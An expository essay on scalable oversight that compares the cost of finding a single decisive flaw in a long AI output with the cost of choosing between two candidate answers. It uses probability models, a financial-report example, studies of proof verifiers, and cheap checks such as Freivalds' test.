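# Finding one hidden flaw in a long AI output versus choosing between two candidate answers

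## Checking one answer and choosing between two: the argument

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot easily evaluate. It arises in training, where people or other models rate outputs so that a system can learn from the ratings, and in use, where someone has to decide whether to rely on an output. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) describes a widening gap between the tasks AI systems can attempt and the tasks on which people can reliably evaluate the result. His example is a language model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs that human readers tend to miss.

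Much of the difficulty is that judging AI output takes a lot of human time. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* focuses on an AI system whose actions a person would eventually understand given enough time for each, but which takes far too many actions to allow that time. An oversight technique is then useful if it delivers the same quality of judgement for less human work. On other tasks, extra time would not help the judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A judge who would misread a passage however long she looked at it gains little from knowing which passage to read, so the argument below applies mainly to tasks where the problem is a lack of time.

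One proposed way to greatly reduce a judge's work is to ask which of two outputs on the same question is right, instead of whether a single long output contains any error. To choose between the two, the judge may need to look only at the places where they conflict.

### The two tasks

The judge is the person or model that decides whether an output is right, usually with less time or skill than its author. A unit is a part of the output that the judge checks in one go, such as a proof step, a claim or a function. A decisive flaw is an error that alone makes the whole output unacceptable.

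In single-output judging, the judge receives one output and accepts or rejects it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) formalises this task for scientific problems. A verifier receives a problem x and a candidate solution y and returns "pass" or "reject", and y is valid if it belongs to S(x), the set of all correct solutions to x. The judge can make two kinds of error, accepting a flawed output (false acceptance) or rejecting a sound one (false rejection). Google DeepMind researchers have built a training method on the same task. In their experiments, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model reads one solution to a mathematics problem, together with a critic's objections, and decides whether the answer is correct without a second solution to compare it with.

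Accepting an output of n units means claiming that every unit is sound, while rejecting it means claiming only that at least one unit contains a decisive flaw. A sound unit can still contain errors, as long as none of them is decisive. For example, the grading instructions in *OPV* (2025), a work on checking long chains of model reasoning, require the grader to examine every small inference, but to count a solution as correct if a later step repairs an earlier mistake, or if one of several approaches holds up and the conclusion is right. Which errors are decisive also depends on how the output will be used. Nie and colleagues point out that an error that is harmless in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

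An output can fail by leaving something out, so an experiment has to count each required item as a unit even when it is absent. The word "right" in the definition can refer to the final answer alone or to everything that leads up to it. Kenton and colleagues have their judge rule on the final answer only, so a correct result with a bad derivation should pass. If a judge also has to rely on the intermediate figures, those must be right too, which makes the conjunction longer.

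In a forced choice, the judge receives two outputs on the same question and must pick the better one, with no option to reject both. The usual assumption is that exactly one is right. Experimenters can guarantee this, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which takes multiple-choice questions and keeps the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. Someone who asks an AI system for two reports has no such guarantee. Not every two-answer protocol forces a choice. In the one Bowman describes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), the judge may stay at 50–50 if neither side has made a satisfactory case.

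### A financial report and its rival

Suppose an AI system writes a report on a company group's revenue for 2025. The report has 200 units: figures from the subsidiaries' accounts, calculations on those figures, and statements about which accounting rule applies. It contains at most a few decisive flaws and possibly none. The report's total is €412 million, and an analyst has one afternoon to decide whether her firm can use it.

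The report contains one decisive flaw. Unit 137 includes €14 million that one subsidiary received from another, and sales inside a group do not belong in the group's revenue. The figure matches the subsidiary's ledger and the addition is correct, so nothing about the unit looks odd. A misspelt name in unit 52 is also an error, but one the firm can tolerate.

Now the analyst gets a second report on the same question, with a total of €398 million. She traces both totals back through their subtotals to the item where the reports differ, and looks up who bought the goods. In this way she reaches unit 137 without reading the 136 units before it.

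### The premises

The case for comparison rests on five premises:

1. One decisive flaw suffices to make the whole output unacceptable.
2. The judge does not know where a flaw is, or whether there is one.
3. To establish that there is no decisive flaw, the judge has to cover every unit.
4. Two outputs with conflicting answers differ somewhere, and the differences show the judge where to look.
5. Exactly one of the two outputs is right.

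If all five hold, a judge of one output has to check all of it, while a judge choosing between two only has to settle the disagreement set, the places where the outputs say incompatible things.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of a decisive flaw. Quality elsewhere does not compensate for the flaw, so averaging over units is the wrong way to score an answer. Nie and colleagues accordingly estimate the probability that each error proposed against a solution is real and substantial, and use the highest of these probabilities as the solution's score.

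Premises 2 and 3 together imply that checking a single report takes a lot of reading. If the analyst reads 150 of the 200 units, she has a one-in-four chance of missing a lone flaw in a random place, even if she recognises every flaw she reads. The later sections on reading effort and quick checks examine premise 3, since for some outputs one test can cover all units at once. The section on critics examines premise 2. A critic is a model or person that searches the output for errors and reports them to the judge, who can then learn where to look without a second output.

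The logic of premise 4 is simple. If each report derives its total correctly from the units beneath it, different totals require at least one different unit, and if one of the derivations contains a slip, the slip is itself a difference. How much this helps in practice has to be tested. Leike proposes an experiment in which someone plants a subtle flaw in a real response and an evaluator then sees either the original or the altered version. The evaluator sees only one because, he remarks, the task would be "quite easy" with both. He is stating an expectation, not a measurement, and it concerns a best case, because the two versions are identical except at the flaw. Two reports from separate runs of a model will also differ in wording, order and method in many places where neither is wrong. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives an example closer to ordinary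 use, with two solutions to a counting problem. One of them miscounts rotations, an error that a judge might miss when reading that solution alone but that stands out when the two counting strategies are side by side. The later section on settling differences discusses how much work it takes to trace a conflict in the final answers to the unit behind it.

Premise 5 matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. If two reports give different totals for the same quantity, at least one is wrong, but both could be. When the analyst finds the double counting in the first report and adopts the second, she has not read most of the second report's units and relies on premise 5 to assume they are sound. Without that premise, her work supports only the conclusion that the second report is better on the point in dispute.

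There is evidence that the premise often fails in work of this kind. For *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt professional tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. They sorted the resulting claims into disputed ones, on which the attempts differed, and consensus ones, on which all ten agreed. At least one attempt was correct on 74% of the disputed claims, but on the remaining quarter or so, every version was wrong. Of the consensus values, 34% were incorrect, and comparing the attempts would not have exposed those errors. These are grades for individual claims on one benchmark, so they do not directly give the rate at which both reports in a pair are unacceptable, but they make it unsafe to assume that such pairs are rare.

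A worked example by Zhang and colleagues shows how both problems can occur in one line of a report. The task asks for a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft of the accounts, and a third takes 120 million from the final version. The version history shows that 120 million is correct. But all three attempts give the figure in dollars, and the accounts are in euros. A judge who looks only where the attempts differ will choose the right number but leave the currency wrong. The later sections on misleading comparisons and on experimental design return to premise 5.

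### Witnesses

A witness is a specific item that shows a flaw to anyone who checks it. For Leike's buggy code base, the witness is an input together with the line that goes wrong on that input. Finding the bug may take days, but a programmer who has the line and the input can run the code and see the error. In the financial report, the witness is unit 137 together with the record that names the buyer as another company in the group.

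According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), referees of mathematical papers work in the same two stages, first suspecting a step and then checking whether it contains a real and fatal error. Nie and colleagues measured the gap between the stages with the model gpt-oss-120b on research-level mathematics. They used AUROC, the probability that a random flawed item receives a higher rejection score than a random sound one, where guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged whether one proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The difference is not a pure measure of how much pointing the model to an error helps, because one score comes from a set of solutions and the other from a set of proposed errors. It also leaves out the work of proposing the right error.

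Some witnesses are long. Answering a question during his talk, Leike considered a code base in which only a complicated test case can prove that a bug exists. The judge then has to check the test case for errors before accepting it as proof, and may need help with that too.

There is usually no witness that proves a report sound. "This report contains a decisive flaw" is an existential claim, and one instance proves it. "This report contains no decisive flaw" is a universal claim about 200 units, so the analyst can't prove it by pointing to a single line. Mathematics offers exceptions, which *The Refutation Gap* (2026) traces to work by McConnell and colleagues on certifying algorithms. These algorithms return a witness with each result so that the user can check the result without trusting the program. Witnesses can prove negative answers too. For instance, a matching in a network is a set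 of links no two of which share an endpoint, and a structure known as an odd-set cover can prove that no larger matching exists, so the user does not have to try all the larger ones. Such certificates depend on the structure of the problem, and a report full of judgements about accounting rules will rarely have one. At the other extreme, Bowman concedes that his own method would make no progress on questions whose correct answer depends on an exponential number of cases.

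This asymmetry explains the saving in a forced choice. Under premise 5, a witness against the first report also proves that the second is right. The judge gets a short proof that a report is sound, which she could not have had for either report alone. The proof's validity depends entirely on the assumption that one of the two is right.

### A different question: is checking easier than producing?

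People often confuse this argument with the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls that claim the recurring finding of a large literature and notes that much depends on it, including the common practice of generating several answers and letting a model select the best. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) separate three versions of the claim. A factual version compares recognising that Paris is the capital of France with recalling it; a computational version compares checking a solution with finding one; and an aesthetic version concerns people who can recognise great prose but could never write it. All three compare producing an answer with judging one, and how far the advantage of judging extends to long outputs remains in dispute.

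Single-output judging and forced choice both start from finished outputs, so comparing them leaves out the work of generating those outputs. They differ in how many outputs the judge sees and which question she has to answer. Leike mixes this kind of comparison with one between evaluation and generation when he offers the bug as an example of evaluation being easier, because finding a bug and confirming it are both parts of evaluation. Nie and colleagues keep the two comparisons separate and describe the difference between discovering an error and validating a proposed one as a second gap, within verification.

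The two questions can have different answers for the same report. Suppose a person would need 40 hours to write it, ten hours to check it fully at three minutes per unit, and half an hour to settle its disagreement with the second report. Checking then takes a quarter as long as writing, and choosing takes a twentieth as long as checking. If the full check also took 40 hours, checking would save no time over writing, but choosing would still take half an hour.

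## Reading one long output for a single flaw: how the cost grows

The analyst needs at most the ten hours that a full check takes, and she may finish much sooner if the report is bad. If it is good, she has to read all 200 units, which gives her 200 chances to object to something correct.

### How many units the judge reads

The judge splits the output into units, checks them in order, and stops at the first decisive flaw she can confirm. If she finds none, she accepts the output. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells a model to check proofs the same way, stopping at the first error and giving its judgement. That is enough for a verdict, but a judge who also wants the output repaired has to read on. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025)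 therefore tell their verifier to skip only the steps that rely on an error and to keep checking independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases.

Suppose that k decisive flaws lie at random places among n units and that the judge recognises every flaw she reads. The flaws divide the n − k sound units into k + 1 stretches, some of them possibly empty, with an average length of (n − k)/(k + 1). The judge reads the first stretch and then the first flaw, so she can expect to make

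(n − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (n + 1)/(k + 1)

checks. For 200 units and one flaw that is about 100 checks, or five hours of the analyst's time. With nine flaws it is about 20 checks, or one hour. With no flaw she makes all 200.

The best outputs therefore take the longest to judge. As AI systems make fewer errors per page, judging a page takes longer, until the judge is reading nearly everything. Doubling an output's length also doubles the time needed to accept it, unless some test covers many units at once.

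The formula underestimates how much reading is needed when flaws are clustered. If a misread ledger puts nine wrong figures side by side in one table, the analyst has to read almost as far as she would for a single flaw.

### False alarms add up

So far the judge has never objected to a sound unit. Let a be her false alarm rate, the chance that she flags a unit that is sound. If her mistakes on different units are independent, the chance that she wrongly rejects a sound output of n units is

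1 − (1 − a)^n.

A reader who raises a false alarm on 1% of sound units will reject 87% of sound 200-unit outputs. To reject only 5% of them, she must raise a false alarm on no more than about one sound unit in 3,900.

The same power law appears in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), a benchmark of machine-checkable proofs in a deliberately small formal notation. If a checker handles each step correctly with probability p, a correct proof of N steps passes with probability p^N. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, 94% of correct 60-step proofs would pass, as would 82% of correct 200-step proofs. These figures are predictions from the formula, not measured accuracies.

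A high false alarm rate can also make a judge look good. A judge who flags 90% of flawed units and 1% of sound ones will reject 98.6% of 200-unit outputs that contain a single flaw, but also 87% of those that contain none. In many of her correct rejections, she stops at a sound unit before reaching the flaw, but an experiment that records only the verdict will credit her with finding it.

The natural remedy for false alarms is for the judge to take a second, slower look at anything that seems wrong before she rejects the output. To bring a 1% false alarm rate down to one in 3,900, she has to dismiss 38 of every 39 false alarms on the second look, without also dismissing real flaws. Huang and Yang include such a stage as an option, in which a model reviews the verifier's list of objections and deletes the mistaken ones. The later section on critics discusses this division between finding errors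 and validating them.

### How sharp the judge has to be

A simple model shows how much better a judge must be at assessing single units to handle long outputs. Suppose her impression of how suspicious each unit looks can be expressed as a score. Scores for sound units follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for flawed units have the same spread but a mean of d', called discriminability. The judge flags every unit whose score exceeds a threshold c.

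To flag 90% of flawed units, she has to set c 1.28 below the mean for flawed units, so d' = c + 1.28. The limit on false alarms determines c. If she may reject 5% of sound outputs, c is 1.64 for an output with one unit, and she needs a d' of about 2.9. For 20 units, c rises to 2.80 and d' to 4.1, and for 200 units they rise to 3.47 and 4.8.

The required d' grows slowly because the tails of a normal distribution thin out fast. But most judges can't raise their d' just because the output is longer. A judge whose d' stays at 2.9 and who raises her threshold to avoid rejecting sound 200-unit outputs will flag only 29% of flawed units. The model is also least reliable at the low false-alarm rate this task requires. A rate of one in 3,900 depends on the few sound units that look strangest, and real impressions may not follow a normal curve that far out.

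### Fewer long outputs are sound

A longer output is also more likely to contain a decisive flaw. If each unit has a 0.5% chance of containing one, independently of the others, 90% of 20-unit outputs are sound but only 37% of 200-unit outputs are. The table lists this share, the base rate, with the other quantities. Its last two columns are for a judge allowed to reject 5% of sound outputs.

| Units | Sound outputs, at 0.5% flaws per unit | Sound outputs rejected, at 1% false alarms per unit | False alarm rate that keeps such rejections at 5% | d' needed for a 90% hit rate | Hit rate if d' stays at 2.9 |
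|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1% | 1 in 20 | 2.9 | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 18% | 1 in 390 | 4.1 | 55% |
| 200 | 37% | 87% | 1 in 3,900 | 4.8 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | over 99.9% | 1 in 19,500 | 5.2 | 17% |

As the base rate of sound outputs falls, getting one takes more checking. Suppose the analyst never errs and keeps ordering new 200-unit reports until one passes. On average, she reads 127 units of each report before she rejects it or reaches the end, and she needs 2.7 reports to get a sound one. That takes about 345 checks, or 17 hours. With 400-unit reports, it takes about 1,285 checks, or 64 hours, which is almost four times the work for twice the length.

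Acceptance is also weaker evidence that a longer output is sound. If the judge flags 90% of flawed units, each unit has a 0.05% chance of containing a flaw she missed. About one in ten of the 200-unit outputs she accepts will then be flawed, as will about four in ten of the 1,000-unit outputs. These figures assume that every output has the same flaw rate. If the rate varies between outputs, more of the long ones will be sound than the formula predicts.

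### What repeated passes buy

A judge who is afraid of missing something can read the output again. Let h be her hit rate, the chance that she flags a flawed unit. If her passes are independent, r of them find a given flaw with probability

1 − (1 − h)^r.

If a reader has a 70% chance of catching the flaw in one pass, the chance rises to 91% after two independent passes and 99.8% after five. Five full passes through the analyst's report would take 50 hours. They would also raise the chance of a false alarm. If one pass wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs, five independent passes wrongly reject 23%.

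However, passes by the same judge are not independent. An error that gets through the first pass is more likely than average to be one that this judge can't detect. Han (2026) models this in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* by giving each error its own chance of getting past the judge. In one example, half of the answers are initially correct, correct answers always pass, and an error has on average a 30% chance of passing one check. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that pass five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same error, the share is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. After ten checks, it is still 1.8%.

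Some errors may be invisible to a judge however often she looks. If she can never catch 10% of errors, no number of passes can lift her hit rate above 90%. Han also shows that when a judge is unreliable on sound answers, extra checks can make matters worse by removing correct answers faster than wrong ones. His numbers come from theory and simulated data. As evidence that blind spots are large in practice, he cites Tsui's study of 14 open models. The models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when they came from outside.

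Reported gains from repetition are modest, as this account predicts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The later evaluations added little because the model's biases on hard examples recurred. That test involved choosing between attempts at a task, so it is evidence about whether passes are independent, but not direct evidence about finding a flaw. *VStress* (2026) ran a simulation that held the error rate of a single verdict fixed and varied only how errors depended on one another. A majority vote of five improved balanced accuracy (the average of the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection) by 11 percentage points when the errors were independent and by 5 when they shared a cause in the prompt.

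Adding a review by a different model helps more than repeating a review by the same one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Pairs of reviews by the same model overlapped by 52% on average. If that overlap holds for the pair that found 42.7%, each review found about 32% of the errors, and two independent reviews at that rate would have found about 54%.

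Song's result does not prove that using different models helps in itself. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model may have been the better reviewer. The same-model reviews are also harder to audit because their records lack the raw model output.

### Rejecting on any objection

A judge that makes several passes needs a rule for combining them. If each pass independently has a 40% chance of finding a flaw, at least three of five passes will find it only 32% of the time, while at least one will find it 92% of the time. Majority voting filters out false alarms, but it also discards correct detections whenever most passes miss the flaw.

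*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the stricter rule, which rejects a proof if any pass reports an error. It compares three ways to organise the passes. In the simple version, a model reads the whole proof several times. In the vertical version, it reads the proof once in chunks, with a separate call for each chunk. In the progressive version, it checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a call reports an error. Three rounds of this take at most seven calls.

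One of their tests used 300 graded solutions to problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level, and counted a solution as correct only if it had full marks. GPT-5-mini, reading each solution once, accepted 92% of the correct ones, and its combined score implies that it rejected about 68% of the flawed ones. Progressive checking rejected 84% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 86% of the correct ones. Majority voting made almost no difference.

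In the model above, most of this gain comes from a stricter threshold. For whole proofs, the two pairs of rates correspond to a d' of about 1.9 for the single reading and 2.1 for progressive checking. Progressive checking is therefore slightly better at telling flawed proofs from sound ones, and it rejects proofs much more readily.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by the harmonic mean of its acceptance and rejection rates. They measured cost in output tokens, converting input tokens at their lower price. With GPT-5-mini, a single reading scored 0.78 and used about 3,000 tokens, while twelve complete readings scored 0.87 and used 35,700. Progressive checking scored 0.85 with 7,100 tokens, achieving most of the improvement at a fifth of the cost. With the smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive checking scored slightly higher than twelve readings, 0.79 against 0.77.

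These results also allow a check on the formula for false alarms. A single reading wrongly rejected about 8% of correct solutions. If the twelve readings had been independent, together they would have wrongly rejected 62%, and the score could not have exceeded 0.55. A score of 0.87 is possible only if the twelve readings together accepted at least 77% of the correct solutions, so the false alarms must have fallen largely on the same solutions. Dependence between readings limits how much repetition raises the hit rate, but here it also limited how many correct solutions were wrongly rejected.

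Some of these repeated objections were right. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 solutions that the benchmark listed as correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected under progressive checking. In ten, the model had found a critical error that the human graders had missed, and in six a minor one. Its other four objections were nonsense, as were 18 of 20 from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reliability of an any-objection rule therefore depends on the quality of the objections. The human labels in such experiments also need checking, especially when the judge under test is strong.

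Varying the prompts is a middle way between relying on one objection and requiring a majority. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to write 12 prompts that make the same model look for errors in different ways, such as testing how theorems are used or following the chain of entailments. GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 annotated errors using all 12 prompts, but only 108 using the strictest one alone. The agent had refined the prompts on those same 140 errors, so the result doesn't show how well they would work on new proofs.

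Individual prompts in the set wrongly rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. For actual judging, Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it, so a rejection required five objections. The rule raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% across the smaller models. It also made their three judgements of the same proof agree more often.

### Strict checking of every step

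A judge can demand a positive justification for each unit instead of asking whether anything looks wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested this on 21 AI-written, expert-checked proofs of research-level results, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The system splits a proof into steps and marks each one as open. For each open step, a model must write out the reasoning in finer detail and list what the step uses from earlier in the proof and from outside it, with a proof or an exact source for every outside result.

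A step counts as verified only if this expansion succeeds. To mark a step as flawed, the model needs a witness, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and must confirm the flaw in a second investigation. The system accepts a proof when every step is verified. It rejects the proof when it confirms a flaw or when five consecutive attempts bring no progress, so a step that nobody can justify eventually leads to rejection, even if nobody can show that it is false.

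Sun compared the system with three simpler methods and averaged the results over three runs. A rejection counted as correct only if it named a step that was wrong.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 | Correct in total, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one verdict on the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, told to read strictly, one verdict on the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
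| Codex 5.4, each sentence checked separately | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-level system | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The step-level system was the only method that let no invalid proof through. It was no more accurate overall than checking sentence by sentence, since it caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one. With so few proofs, the result supports splitting a proof up more than it supports the system's elaborate bookkeeping. Another trial weakens the case even for splitting, because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or non-trivial gaps. He suspects that the material was in the model's training data, because the problems and comments on them are public.

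The three valid proofs that the system failed to verify are examples of false alarms in expert work. Two of them answer the same problem, and both failed over the same unstated convention. The problem mentions a positive semi-definite matrix, which by definition may have zeros on its diagonal, but specialists assume it has none. The formula 1 − (1 − a)^n treats false alarms as independent, but a judge who does not know a convention will raise one at every place where the text relies on it, and in every text from that field.

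Strictness can also do far more harm than it did in Sun's test. Naik and colleagues compared general grading prompts, including one that requires a strict check of each step in turn. With that prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but largely by rejecting correct ones too, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model working step by step may miss parts of the wider argument that resolve an apparent problem in one step.

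### How large a unit should be

The size of the units an output is cut into matters only if it changes how well the judge can tell flawed units from sound ones. If the false alarm rate stayed at 1% per unit, using 20 units instead of 200 would reduce the share of sound outputs rejected from 87% to 18%. But a unit ten times as long contains ten times as much to object to, so the rate could rise. At 10% per unit, the judge would reject 88% of sound outputs, about the same as with 200 units.

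In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) had six models check between one and eight planned software actions per call. With more actions per call, the models rejected more flawed and sound actions alike but were no better at telling them apart, largely because they couldn't see the results of earlier actions. GPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern when rating single proof steps in *LUCID* (2026). It rated steps of up to 200 characters as correct 7 to 10 percentage points less often than they actually were, and longer steps 30 points less often. Long steps also tend to come late in a solution and contain calculations, so length may not be the only cause.

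Checking small units also helps because it removes the surrounding text that makes a bad inference look plausible. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often make local errors in proofs that the same models reject when shown the inference alone. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a method that rewrites a proof as separate blocks and checks them one by one made 28% fewer false objections per proof than the baseline, over eight runs.

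But each unit has to come with whatever it depends on. Huang and colleagues supply the complete proof with every chunk so that the model can check the chunk in context. A judge who read an entire 200-unit output to check each unit would read 40,000 units, and doubling the output's length would quadruple the reading.

### Contradictions and omissions

Some flaws appear only when two units are compared. Suppose unit 12 of the report treats a subsidiary as sold in March, and unit 171 includes its revenue for the whole year. Each statement may look fine when the analyst reads it alone. A report of 200 units has 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs, and one of 400 units has 79,800. At ten seconds per pair, comparing all the pairs in the 200-unit report takes 55 hours, against ten hours for reading the units. If the analyst may wrongly reject 5% of sound outputs of that length, she can raise a false alarm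 on only about one pair in 388,000.

A sensible judge keeps a list of dates, quantities and definitions and compares only units that concern the same item, rather than every pair. If each unit depends on three others, there are 600 links to check, and the amount of checking is again proportional to length. The hard part is knowing which links exist. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* gives an example from a proof about a set S of numbers. An early proposition shows only that S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses it as if it showed that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The block-by-block version puts the exact wording of the proposition next to the proof of the lemma, so the jump is visible within one block. The judge must then check that the rewritten proof is faithful to the original.

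Omissions are harder to catch because the judge can't find them in the text. If the financial report leaves out a subsidiary, all 200 units may be correct while the total is wrong. The analyst will notice only if she has a list of subsidiaries from another source. The time this check takes depends on the length of that list, not the length of the report. If no list exists, she has to draw one up, which may require much of the knowledge needed to write the report.

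Models that check proofs for completeness do miss such gaps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared a completeness checker and its companion answer checker with the judgements of GPT-5.4. Manual inspection of the 17 disagreements found the checker wrong in 13, and in ten of these it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. A capable reader may even fill the gap without noticing. Naik and colleagues describe a proof with an incomplete case analysis. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the missing justification itself and then approved the proof. One of their prompts uses this habit by having the model repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

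## When one long output can be checked cheaply

A judge who reads a sound output has to check every unit. She can sometimes avoid most of that work, so before she starts reading she should ask four questions:

1. Does the task come with a rule that tests the final answer and ignores the working?
2. Can a program check every step?
3. Is there a random test that a flaw anywhere in the output would fail with a known, large probability?
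4. Is there a quick test for the kind of flaw she has most reason to expect?

### Answers that carry their own test

A completed Sudoku grid is correct if it keeps the digits given at the start and each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. The solver may have tried and abandoned thousands of placements, but the judge can ignore them because the rules apply only to the finished grid. Factorisation works the same way. A judge can check the claim that 8,633 = 89 × 97 with one multiplication, even if the search for the factors took 200 pages and contained mistakes.

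*RLVE* (2025), a set of training tasks for language models, relies on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. It creates Sudoku puzzles by hiding cells of a complete grid and checks answers against the rules, so it doesn't need a program that can solve Sudoku. In such cases, the judge saves work because she can check the short answer without checking the long working. If she also has to rely on the intermediate figures, she has to check those too.

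Other tests can justify rejecting an output but not accepting it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from science. Conservation laws can rule out some wrong answers about a physical system with little effort. But a candidate reading frame, a stretch of DNA that a cell might translate into protein, can pass several quick checks and fail only under a longer scan.

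The analyst can use a test of this kind to find the double counting in unit 137. She adds up the internal sales that the report removed from revenue and compares the total with the internal purchases in the buyers' accounts. If the report left €14 million of internal sales in revenue, the totals differ by €14 million. This comparison detects double counting in any of the 200 units, provided that the buyers' accounts are complete and no errors cancel out. It would not reveal a wrong exchange rate.

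### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks every step quickly and raises almost no false alarms. The judge reads the theorem, the definitions it uses and any assumptions, so her work depends on their length and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

She still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what she wanted to know. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study how a person with limited time can question a language model before accepting its claim. They warn that checking a formal object does not show that it faithfully represents the original ordinary-language claim. For example, a machine-checked proof that the report's figures add up to €412 million would be valid even with the €14 million still in the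 sum.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the standard method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries of the result, or n³ in all. Suppose someone claims that a matrix C equals AB. A single wrong entry anywhere in C makes the claim false.

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that needs far fewer multiplications, about 3n². The judge draws a random vector t of n zeros and ones. She multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the product with C times t. If AB = C, the two results are always equal.

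For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose that C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| t | Bt | A(Bt) | Ct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
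| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

The false claim passes half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that no false claim can pass more often. Suppose C is wrong in row j and column k, and fix every entry of t except the k-th. Entry j of the difference between the two sides then has two possible values, one for when the k-th entry of t is 0 and one for when it is 1. These values differ by the error in that entry of C, so at most one of them can be zero. With r independent vectors, a false claim passes every test with probability at most (1/2)^r.

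A wider choice of random numbers makes each test stronger. *Maverick* (2026) describes a method for handing a language model's calculations to an outside computer. The method works in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. If the field has F elements and the judge draws each entry of the vector at random from all of them, a wrong product passes one test with probability at most 1/F. Modulo 101, one test brings that risk below 1%.

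The judge doesn't have to search for the error because each test adds up whole rows, so an error in any position can show up in a sum. Each test still uses every entry and takes more work for larger matrices, but the number of tests stays the same. For n = 1,000, seven tests take 21 million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying the matrices directly.

How much computation the test saves depends on what is being computed. *Maverick* points out that for the product of a matrix and a single vector, the test takes on the order of n² operations, the same as doing the calculation. The judge also needs the original numbers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proving that a language model's computation was done correctly, notes that an auditor can't run the test if the model's weights are secret and the auditor has only a cryptographic commitment to them (a sealed record that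 prevents later changes).

### Proofs in which an error spreads

An ordinary proof of a false statement can contain just one well-hidden error. The survey *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes a format that avoids this problem. A judge reads a few randomly chosen places in the proof, and if the statement is false, she has a substantial probability of finding a violation, however long the proof is. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* (2022), six computer scientists showed in 1992 that every mathematical proof can be written in this format. In one version from the survey, the judge reads only three bits and catches a false statement almost half the time. If she repeats the check seven times, reading 21 bits in all, the risk of accepting a false statement falls below 1%.

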